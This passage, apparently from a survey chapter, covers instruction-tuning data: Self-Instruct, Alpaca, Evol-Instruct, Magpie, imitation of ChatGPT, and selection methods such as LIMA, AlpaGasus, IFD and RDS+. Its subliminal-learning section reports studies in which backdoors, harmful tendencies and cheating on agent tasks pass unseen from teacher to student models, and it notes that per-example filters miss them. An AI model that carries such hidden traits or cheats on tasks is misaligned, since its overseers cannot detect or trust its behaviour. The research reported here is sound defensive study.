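Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the lowest WildBench scores of the three kinds of new answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow them less closely. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the difference between the wrong day and the unlabelled axis.

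A complaint may also concern only part of an answer. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that only one word was allowed. The paper's method computes the probability of each token in the old answer with and without the objection in the context, then takes the difference of the logarithms. Suppose the comma after "YES" has a probability of 0.6 without the objection and 0.05 with it. The difference is −2.48, so the method penalizes the comma, and it judges "YES" separately. The model must be able to interpret the objection correctly for this to work. The method goes beyond SFT, which can only imitate a token or ignore it.

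### Human-written answers in recent models

Developers often keep their instruction-tuning data private, so it is hard to establish how much human-written response data they still use. Muse Glimmer 30B was still trained partly on human-written demonstrations in 2026, but DeepSeek-R1's second SFT stage used reasoning answers generated by a model.

Conversation logs can be useful even when their answers are outdated. Zheng and colleagues noted in 2023 that the users' requests were valuable on their own, since a developer could have a better model answer them again.

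## Instruction data written by language models

Synthetic instruction data are demonstrations in which a language model wrote the request, the response or both. Each demonstration costs a developer about a cent or less, and the developer can choose its subject and difficulty. The main weakness of synthetic data is that the model's mistakes and habits enter the training data too.

Developers use language models to produce instruction data in three ways that differ in the source of the content. In what Han and colleagues call self-improvement, a model writes new tasks based on a few seed tasks, answers them and trains on the answers. Only the seed tasks and the filters add anything from outside the model. In distillation, a stronger teacher model produces the data, which can give the student facts and solutions that it would not have produced itself. In the third method, a model rewrites existing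 material, for instance by making an old instruction harder.

Instruction backtranslation uses a language model to write instructions for answers that people wrote. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model on a small set of demonstrations and had it write instructions for web documents. A page on pruning roses might become the response to "How should I prune my roses?" The model then selected the best pairs for the next round of training. After two rounds, it outscored all other LLaMA-based models that did not use distillation on the Alpaca leaderboard.

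### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3, a base model, write the data for its own instruction tuning. Several of them had worked on Super-NaturalInstructions, and they thought that human-written collections leaned too heavily towards familiar benchmark tasks. They and their lab colleagues wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one example. A program then repeated four steps:

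1. It put eight instructions from the pool into a prompt, six by people and two by GPT-3, and GPT-3 wrote new ones.
2. GPT-3 labelled each new instruction as a classification task or not, with 31 worked examples in the prompt.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and then an output for most tasks. For classification tasks, it wrote the possible labels first and then an input for each label.
4. Filters removed unsuitable instructions and examples, and the remaining instructions joined the pool.

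When GPT-3 wrote inputs first for a classification task such as detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly every example had the same label. Having it write the label before the input fixed this problem.

The filters were simple rules that dropped instructions mentioning images or graphs, examples with the same input but different outputs, and outputs that repeated the input. To keep the pool varied, a new instruction also needed a ROUGE-L overlap below 0.7 with every instruction already there. This rule removes near-copies but can miss paraphrases. If the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea", the filter rejects "Write a short poem about the sea", which has an overlap of 0.92. It accepts "Compose verses on the ocean", which is the same task but has an overlap of only 0.18.

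The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, whose outputs averaged 19 words. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them and the input was appropriate in 79%, but the output was acceptable in only 58%. All three were right in 54%.

GPT-3 improved greatly after SFT on this data. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on the 119 held-out tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, with the task definition but no worked examples in the prompt. The InstructGPT model is an early version that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations.

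| Model with 175 billion parameters | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 tuned on its own Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT, early version | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 tuned on both Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

Data with so many errors could still help this much because untuned GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop, so it had a great deal to gain from examples that merely had the right form. Wang and colleagues report that most of the faulty examples were at least in the correct format or partly right. This agrees with Kung and Peng's experiments, in which the answer format accounted for most of the early gain on classification tasks.

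The researchers also wrote 252 requests like those users might make, such as drafting emails, and graded the answers themselves. The self-tuned model came within 5 percentage points of the early InstructGPT and did much better than GPT-3 tuned on either benchmark collection. Performance nearly levelled off after 16,000 instructions, but improving the answers still helped. GPT-3 did 10% better when tuned on a version of the data in which a later InstructGPT model had rewritten all the outputs, though this was distillation rather than self-improvement.

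### Alpaca and Evol-Instruct

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to a small open model in *Alpaca*. They gave the 175 seed tasks to text-davinci-003, the later InstructGPT model, and collected 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on this data took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The researchers warned that this test was limited and that Alpaca seemed to state falsehoods more often than text-davinci-003. For example, Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974.

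Instructions written by language models tend to be easy. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which makes them harder by having ChatGPT rewrite them. In each round, a program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random for each instruction. Five make the instruction more demanding by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding complicated input such as a table or code. The sixth produces a new, rarer instruction in the same field. A request for a packing list might become a request for one that fits a 20-litre backpack, and the next round might add a flight with liquid limits. Most rewrites can add only 10 to 20 words, because suddenly adding many extremely complex instructions would harm the tuned model's performance on other requests.

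ChatGPT then answers each new instruction. A rewrite is discarded if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing, if it copies phrases from the rewriting prompt, or if the answer is shorter than 80 words and contains "sorry". The original instruction then goes back into the pool for another attempt. Starting from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, four rounds gave a total of about 250,000. Without failures, the total would have been 260,000, so these rules discarded only about one rewrite in twenty. None of them checks whether an answer is correct, so many wrong answers probably passed, given the error rate in Self-Instruct.

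To match the number of ShareGPT conversations used for Vicuna, the researchers trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of these examples. Ten annotators ranked the models' answers without knowing their source. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on a new test with many hard requests, and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own test. WizardLM also beat a version of Alpaca trained on answers that ChatGPT had rewritten. This comparison is better evidence that the harder instructions helped, because ChatGPT wrote the answers in both training sets.

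WizardLM won 28.0% of comparisons against ChatGPT on the new test and lost 40.8%. On the hardest requests, however, it won 42.9% and lost 35.0%. It would be surprising if a student with 7 billion parameters had overtaken its teacher on the requests that need the most skill, and annotators are least able to spot errors on those requests.

### Magpie

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates instruction data without seed tasks or rewriting prompts. A chat assistant reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. Xu, Jiang and colleagues gave Llama 3's instruction-tuned models only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models continued with a plausible user request and an end marker. The same model then answered the request. Repeating this with random sampling produced 4 million pairs, at a cost per thousand of $0.12 with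 the 8-billion-parameter model and $1.10 with the 70-billion-parameter one.

The method is surprising because SFT usually masks the user's messages, so the model isn't directly trained to write them. Xu and colleagues found that the method works even with models trained this way. They suggested that these models retain some implicit memory of the messages, but did not test this.

A developer can steer the topics with a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to set the assistant's role. For example, describing the assistant as a mathematics tutor yields mathematics questions. Without such steering, more than half of the requests were for information. To continue a conversation after an answer, the program again adds the text that opens a user's turn, though the smaller model sometimes failed to stay in the user's role.

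The researchers then tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on their data and on rival collections. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and GSM8K. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the percentage of requests on which a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4-Turbo's, corrected for length. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems. OpenHermes 2.5 is a mixture of public datasets.

| Training data | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | GSM8K |
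| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5 | 65.6 | 42.9 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.6 | 66.0 | 48.8 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1 million | 12.9 | 65.7 | 67.0 |
| Magpie, 8B teacher, filtered | 300,000 | 22.7 | 64.5 | 52.2 |
| Magpie, 70B teacher, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1 | 64.3 | 47.9 |
| Meta's own tuning of Llama 3 8B | over 10 million | 22.9 | 67.8 | 71.7 |

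Magpie's advantage on AlpacaEval 2 is large, but these collections differ in their teachers as well as their requests. In a closer comparison, the 8B teacher generated 100,000 conversations by the Self-Instruct method. The model trained on them scored 7.2, while the model trained on unfiltered Magpie data from the same teacher scored 22.0. The Magpie set was three times as large, but size alone is a poor explanation, since a model trained on a rival set of 6.47 million conversations scored only 9.1. The source of the requests therefore seems to matter a lot. The teacher's size mattered little, at least before filtering, since the model trained on unfiltered data from the 70B teacher scored 21.7.

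The Magpie models do less well in the table's other two columns. MMLU scores barely vary with the training data, but Magpie's are the lowest by a small margin. On GSM8K, the Magpie models score far below Meta's version, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small share of reasoning requests in their data. When they added 150,000 requests about mathematics, code and reasoning to the 70B teacher's set, the GSM8K score rose from 47.9 to 63.1.

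### Errors and repetition

The audit of Self-Instruct is still a useful warning about error rates, though a base model from 2020 wrote that data and later teacher models are much better. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to rate the quality of Magpie's requests, many of which the same model had written. It rated most of them average or higher, but a model may well miss its own errors.

Loss of diversity is harder to establish. Xu and colleagues state that synthetic data tends to become less varied as a set grows, and that worked examples in the prompt make new instructions resemble the seeds, but they cite earlier work rather than measuring this. The levelling-off in Self-Instruct could be due to repetition, or equally to GPT-3 having learned what it could from such short tasks.

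Tasks written by people can be repetitive too. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, compared each user request in a collection of ChatGPT conversations with the most similar other request there. The average similarity was 8% on BLEU, a measure of shared phrases. It was 61% for a sample of Super-NaturalInstructions, which people wrote.

Recent pipelines often generate several answers and discard the bad ones, as DeepSeek-R1's developers did. This wastes the tokens used for the discarded answers. Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan (2026), in *Know When To Fold 'Em*, describe a pipeline for mathematics and science problems that checks each sample while a model is still writing it. The pipeline applies simple rules to detect arithmetic errors, signs of invented content and faulty formatting after the problem, partway through the solution and at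 its end. Samples that pass then go through a judge model, human checkers and a search for duplicates. In one of their examples, a pipeline that checks only finished solutions uses 875 tokens before rejecting a solution that has 3 × 60 instead of 4 × 60.

Savings depend on how early the checks catch errors. Suppose the problem takes 50 tokens, the first half of the solution 250 and the second half 500. If the checks stop 20% of samples after the problem and another 30% halfway through the solution, the average sample uses 50 + 0.8 × 250 + 0.5 × 500 = 500 tokens instead of 800. Chowdhury and colleagues report savings of 11% to 77% with five models of up to about 8 billion parameters, with no loss of benchmark accuracy.

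They also offer a proof that early rejection leaves the expected quality of the surviving samples unchanged, but the theorem they use concerns the average over all samples, including the rejected ones, so it does not establish this. The result would also be undesirable, since useful checks must raise the quality of the surviving samples. The main risk is that a rule wrongly rejects solutions to one type of problem, making that type rarer in the training data. These rules are also of little use for advice or essays, which have no arithmetic to check.

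### What imitation transfers

In 2023 many people came to believe that cheap imitation had nearly closed the gap between open models and commercial ones. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Gudibande and colleagues tested this belief by training GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B to imitate ChatGPT. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

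About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. Adding imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, but using a larger base model continued to improve them.

Benchmark results were much less favourable. Training on the broad data did not improve accuracy on MMLU, programming problems or Natural Questions (factual questions that people typed into a search engine), and adding more of it sometimes reduced accuracy. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model.

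The crowd workers were apparently responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. The imitator with the most training data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer sampled from ChatGPT. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for plain LLaMA to 98% for that imitator. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explain how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both answers have an overview, a list and a summary, but every point in the imitator's list is wrong. A crowd worker who did not know the subject would have had little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

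Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten question-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had it write 6,000 more in the same style. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions in the benchmark's style | 22 | 27 |

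ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow data closed about a third of the gap for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one. The 6,000 questions probably did not teach the models many of the facts in the test. The benchmark requires an exact match with a short answer, so models that have learned to reply in a few words have an advantage over those that have learned to chat. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge this tension between conversational data and benchmarks. Some of the fall from 17 to 10 may therefore reflect wordier answers rather than lost knowledge.

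Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation is a false promise, and that open-model developers should work on better base models instead. Their argument depends on the imitation data being broad and shallow, with few examples of any one skill, and on the student being much weaker than its teacher. They noted that they had tried only SFT and simple ways of collecting data.

The Magpie results from a year later fit the argument well in a setting where both conditions hold less strictly. Training on general requests more than doubled the AlpacaEval score relative to training on ShareGPT, but left MMLU almost unchanged. The judge was a GPT-4 model, which Gudibande and colleagues had found to favour much the same answers as the crowd workers, so some of the gain may again be style. But training on 150,000 requests concentrated on mathematics, code and reasoning raised the GSM8K score by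 15 points, with a far better base model than LLaMA as the student. Later distillation of reasoning models relied on similarly concentrated data, with the teacher's worked solutions as responses.

The weakness of the student model still matters, however. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, small students remained far less accurate than their teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, even on a single skill. The claim that imitation teaches only style was too broad, but the accompanying warning about human ratings still applies whenever a judge cannot check the answer.

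### Permission to imitate

Training on a commercial model's answers may also breach its terms of use. Alpaca's developers restricted their model to academic research partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models and LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use.

Such terms are hard to enforce by technical means. Gudibande and colleagues collected their broad dataset from conversations that users had already posted publicly, without sending any requests to OpenAI. They also reviewed methods for detecting or slowing imitation, and judged that these often reduce the commercial model's performance too much to be practical.

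Based on their study, Gudibande and colleagues thought that imitation posed little threat to a company whose lead came from a much better base model, but more to one whose lead came from adding private fine-tuning data to a publicly available model. Successful distillation of specific skills weakens the argument that a better base model protects a company. Gudibande and colleagues left open whether developers of open models should keep using imitation and which legal remedies companies might use against it.

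### Subliminal learning

A student model can acquire behaviour from its teacher that nobody selected the data to teach. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT became less toxic as their training data grew, because they picked up its refusals, which were visible in the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can also pass from teacher to student through data that appears unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

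In the basic experiment, a system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls, and the teacher continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers. A student that starts from the same model is fine-tuned on the number lists, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls far more often than it did before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues also reported that a tendency towards harmful behaviour can be passed on this way, and that the effect occurs when the training data is code or written reasoning.

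van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per trait and confirmed the main result for Qwen2.5-7B. They then tried preferences for politicians. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the special prompt, named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers. A student whose teacher had a prompt about Trump named him in about 78%.

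The effect was weaker, however, when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, weaker in Gemma3-4B than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Three animals became less popular after training on "their" numbers. Qwen's behaviour also deteriorated in general, with only about half of its answers about animals valid after this training, compared with 99% before. Restricting the numbers to a single digit strengthened the transfer, although van der Weijden and colleagues had expected a smaller range to leave less room for a hidden signal.

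A filter that inspects examples one at a time would probably not catch this. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate number lists written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from those written by the control. It scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1.

Researchers dispute the conditions for transfer. Most experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, whose width, called the rank, limits how freely it can change the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. With Qwen's default prompt in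 both training and testing, one student named wolves in 50% of its answers. With no system prompt in testing, it did so in 13%, close to the untrained model's 9%.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reject the claim that LoRA is responsible. Lower ranks need higher learning rates, and once they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student trained with rank-1 LoRA named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning also transferred the preference when the dataset was much larger. Penalizing large weight changes had a similar effect to using a low rank, and gave a rank-256 student a preference it otherwise barely showed.

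These results are hard to explain as an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues suggest that any restriction on training favours simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to fit its numbers. They reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show how strong transfer can be rather than how strong it usually is. Their correction concerns the role of LoRA, and transfer still depends on the system prompt.

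Transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues thought this was a requirement for number lists, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the pattern by proposing that the system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and that the student lowers its loss by shifting in the same direction. Adding one model's direction during generation predicted that model's own outputs better than another model's. On this account, a student from another family gains less from copying the shift. Alpaca, a LLaMA student with an OpenAI teacher, was therefore at less risk of transfer than a base model trained on Magpie data from its own tuned version.

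Some transfer that looks subliminal may come from hints that filtering missed. Feng and colleagues describe work by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which a teacher model with a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answered Alpaca's instructions. Rules and a judge model removed every answer that seemed to hint at the preference, but students trained on the rest still acquired it, even when the teacher came from a different model family. Later checks found that people and models could often identify the preference from the remaining answers.

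Traits other than preferences can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that better letter counting, a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) and a tendency to cheat on agent tasks all transferred, though the results were sensitive to the exact setup. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight of the new training tasks it tried, though in summarization a preference for whales transferred almost every time and one for giraffes not at all. It also presents STIFLE, a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming task performance. Its tests used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as both teacher and student, with traits from a system prompt.

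## Quality and quantity: which examples to keep

Developers can easily use language models to generate far more demonstrations than they want to train on. Selection methods are meant to find the subset worth keeping. Papers on selection usually call this subset "high-quality", but "quality" can refer to several different properties.

The quality of training examples involves several properties. If a user asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk, "six minutes" is correct and fits the prompt. An accurate account of how hens form yolks is also correct, but it doesn't fit the prompt. A friendly opening and a numbered list are matters of style. Length is a separate property, although a long answer often looks more careful. Difficulty depends mostly on the request, and this one is easy. Diversity is a property of the whole set, since a thousand excellent answers about eggs would train a poor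 general assistant. These properties can conflict. For example, a filter that selects difficult requests also selects those where the response writer was most likely to make a mistake.

### The LIMA experiment

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens in total.

| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens |
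| --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The researchers took highly rated questions, and the top answer to each, from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A program dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. The researchers picked the Reddit stories by hand because jokes often win the most votes there. They also wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, 13 of which refused all or part of a harmful request.

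Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. They also preferred LIMA to the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. This last comparison is the most informative about data, because the two models differ only in their fine-tuning.

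In their ablations, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models and had ChatGPT grade their answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored about half a point higher than one trained on the same number of unfiltered examples. It also scored higher than a model trained on wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Using up to 16 times as much filtered Stack Exchange data did not improve the score.

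These ablations do not fully separate the effects of quality, diversity and quantity. The quality filter checked correctness only through users' votes, and it also changed the length and style of the answers. In the diversity comparison, the wikiHow articles are more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange answers, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways besides diversity. The quantity test added data from a single source, and its result resembles the earlier finding on Super-NaturalInstructions that extra examples of the same tasks soon stop helping, while new tasks continue to help.

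The main evaluation has limits too. The percentages include ties, so workers strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The people who wrote the test prompts had been in contact with those who wrote the training prompts, and the researchers noticed shared assumptions in the data. They also chose LIMA's checkpoint by hand, using 50 more prompts from the group that wrote the training prompts. Most importantly, the comparison measured which answer people liked and included no tests of mathematics, code or factual knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues had found that crowd workers can miss large differences in accuracy when the style is right. LIMA is therefore good evidence that a thousand examples can make a strong base model a pleasant assistant, but much weaker evidence for its developers' broader claim that almost all capability comes from pretraining.

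### Grading examples with a model

Curating examples by hand takes a lot of work, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 answers from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. With GPT-4 as the judge, LLaMA models trained on this subset beat models trained on all of Alpaca on four sets of requests. They also beat models trained on 9,000 random examples. In a human comparison of the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, the model trained on the subset won 63, tied 64 and lost 33.

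Lowering the threshold to 4.0 kept 39,000 examples but gave a model only about as good as the original Alpaca. Within the top group, more data helped. Training on 9,000 examples beat training on random subsets of 6,000 and 3,000, although about 6,000 were enough to match Alpaca. LIMA's plateau therefore does not hold for every dataset. Alpaca covers many kinds of task, so extra examples may have added more variety than extra Stack Exchange answers did.

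The benchmark results are less impressive. On three of the four benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, training on the filtered set beat training on the full set by less than one point. On MMLU, the full set was ahead by about two points with both model sizes (40.9 against 38.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model). Strict filtering improved the answers that people see, but the 43,000 discarded examples still had some value.

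### Difficulty, diversity and similarity to a target

*From Quantity to Quality* (2023) scores an example without asking for a grade. Its instruction-following difficulty (IFD) compares the model's average loss on a response A with and without the instruction Q:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

The following losses are invented.

| Instruction and response | Loss with instruction | Loss without it | IFD |
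| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris." | 0.77 | 3.10 | 0.25 |
| "Write about exercise" with a general essay on exercise | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| "Give me a recipe for lentil soup" with the same essay | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.25 |

A score above 1 means the instruction makes the response harder to predict, which suggests a mismatch. The method discards such examples and keeps those with the highest scores below 1, on the theory that the model still has to learn how to use these instructions. It would keep the essay and drop the question about France. But a high score can indicate an uninformative instruction as well as a demanding one. The essay scores high because its instruction is vague and the rest of an essay is largely predictable from its first few sentences.

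*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses a version of the score that divides perplexities, which are exponentials of the losses. The same examples score above 1 in both versions, but the rest can be ranked differently. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses only the cut-off at 1, to remove mismatched pairs from training data for Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. This use depends less on the assumption that a high score means a difficult example.

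DEITA selects examples for complexity, quality and diversity. Its developers trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA to reproduce ChatGPT's ratings of complexity and quality, according to *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025). DEITA ranks examples by these scores, then adds them one at a time, skipping any that are too similar to those already chosen. Mirza and colleagues found that the complexity score strongly favours long text.

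LESS instead starts with a few target examples of the task the developer cares about. It briefly trains the model on a random part of the pool, then computes a gradient for each example, which is the direction in which training on that example would change the parameters. If a candidate's gradient points the same way as a target example's, training on the candidate should lower the loss on the target. This measures an example's value for the developer's task more directly than a general grade does, but it requires gradients for the entire pool at three checkpoints.

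Different quality scores may partly measure the same thing. In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the 200 highest-scoring and 200 lowest-scoring WizardLM examples on each of four measures: IFD, the number of topic and task tags, GPT-4o's difficulty rating and a reward model's score. On every measure, the high-scoring examples produced smaller gradients that spread over more directions. Li and colleagues see this as a common basis for different ideas of quality. Length could explain part of the result, because each token adds at most one direction to a weight matrix's gradient, so a short example cannot produce many.

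### Keeping the longest responses

Examples can also be selected by length alone. Mirza and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping the longest responses outperformed more complex methods while using far fewer resources. This is a problem for evaluations that use a model as the judge, because if the judge favours long answers, a model trained on long answers will win comparisons whether or not its answers are more accurate. A selection method tested only this way should at least beat simply choosing the longest responses. Mirza and colleagues also found that scores on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, hardly varied with the selection method. They suggest this is because every subset contained answers written by GPT-4.

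Tests with fixed answers don't need a judge, but their results are still mixed. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, tried many selection methods on a pool of 123,786 examples that had received low grades. With Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the longest responses gave the best average of any selection method on five benchmarks (57.0, against 54.7 for random choice). With Mistral 7B, the same method came near the bottom (42.7, against 48.3 for random choice). Nearly all of Mistral's deficit comes from an MMLU score of 25.4, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. That looks more like a failure to answer in the required format than a loss of knowledge.

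### Selection from millions of examples

Most data selection studies choose about 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 or 200,000, while developers of recent open models train on hundreds of thousands or more. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether selection methods work at that scale. They pooled the datasets behind Tülu 2, an earlier assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, without the original downsampling, and selected up to 2.5 million of the resulting 5.8 million examples. About 70% of the pool came from one dataset.

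The method that did best, RDS+, measures similarity to target examples as LESS does, but it needs no gradients. It runs a language model over an example and takes the internal activity in the last layer at each token, which is a list of numbers h. It then averages these lists, giving the token at position i a weight proportional to i:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} j}$$

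In a three-token example, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens count more because the model has processed more of the text by then. RDS+ computes the same average for each target example and compares its direction with that of each pool example's average. It then cycles through the target examples, each time adding the most similar example left in the pool. To build one dataset for several tasks, it cycles through the tasks in the same way. Averaging the similarities across tasks worked worse (47.9 against 50.9), because similarities for GSM8K were generally higher and would have dominated the selection.

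The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after training on 326,000 examples, the size of Tülu 2's own mixture. The average covers seven tests. SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia passages. In AlpacaEval, a model judges the responses, and the older version used here doesn't correct for their length.

| Selection | Average | GSM8K | SQuAD | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 35.2 | 89.0 | 45.6 |
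| Tülu 2's mixture, chosen by people | 49.5 | 22.7 | 86.9 | 54.4 |
| Similarity by a small embedding model (GTR) | 48.0 | 32.8 | 88.4 | 35.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 47.5 | 21.8 | 87.9 | 43.2 |
| Similarity by a larger embedding model (NV-Embed) | 45.3 | 28.7 | 89.1 | 17.9 |
| Random, unbalanced | 44.5 | 18.0 | 81.5 | 33.9 |
| Medium loss | 41.3 | 13.3 | 86.2 | 20.7 |
| Highest loss | 36.6 | 10.5 | 80.3 | 5.6 |
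| IFD | 35.7 | 21.8 | 17.0 | 57.4 |

Four of the six automatic methods did worse than balanced random choice. IFD had the lowest average in the table, although testing only with a judge would have ranked it first, because it had the best AlpacaEval score. Its SQuAD score accounts for much of the low average, but even without SQuAD it would average 38.9, compared with 40.8 for balanced random choice.

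A larger pool also made several methods worse. When Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples for each task separately, expanding the pool from 200,000 to the full 5.8 million lowered IFD's average from 38.7 to 35.8 but raised RDS+'s from 46.4 to 50.5. A larger pool contains more good examples, but also more odd ones that happen to score highly. LESS averaged 44.2 on the small pool, second to RDS+, and required too much compute to run on the full one.

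RDS+ has an advantage over IFD and the loss-based methods because its target examples come from the same source as the test questions. To check how much this matters, Ivison and colleagues instead used targets from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. The average barely fell, to 50.4, and they concluded that a good target set generalizes to other tasks. Their second experiment, which trained Llama 3.1 8B on 939,000 examples from the pool of 4.8 million behind Tülu 3, does not support this conclusion. RDS+ scored 76.1 with targets from the tests but only 67.3 with Arena Hard, below the 74.7 of balanced random selection, so a developer who uses RDS+ needs to know what the model will be used for.

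The ranking of methods does not always hold on other pools. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the standard RDS+ did worse than random choice with both Mistral and Llama, while LESS did better. Most of those results come from single runs on a pool that lacked the best-rated examples, so they do not overturn the larger study. Mirza and colleagues selected examples for difficulty, quality and diversity, with separate quality checks for code, mathematics and other kinds of request and a fixed share for each kind. Their 50,000 examples from a pool of 707,000 gave Mistral 7B a higher benchmark average than the whole pool did. But when two kinds of request dominated the pool, none of the methods they tested beat random choice.

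### Repairing weak examples

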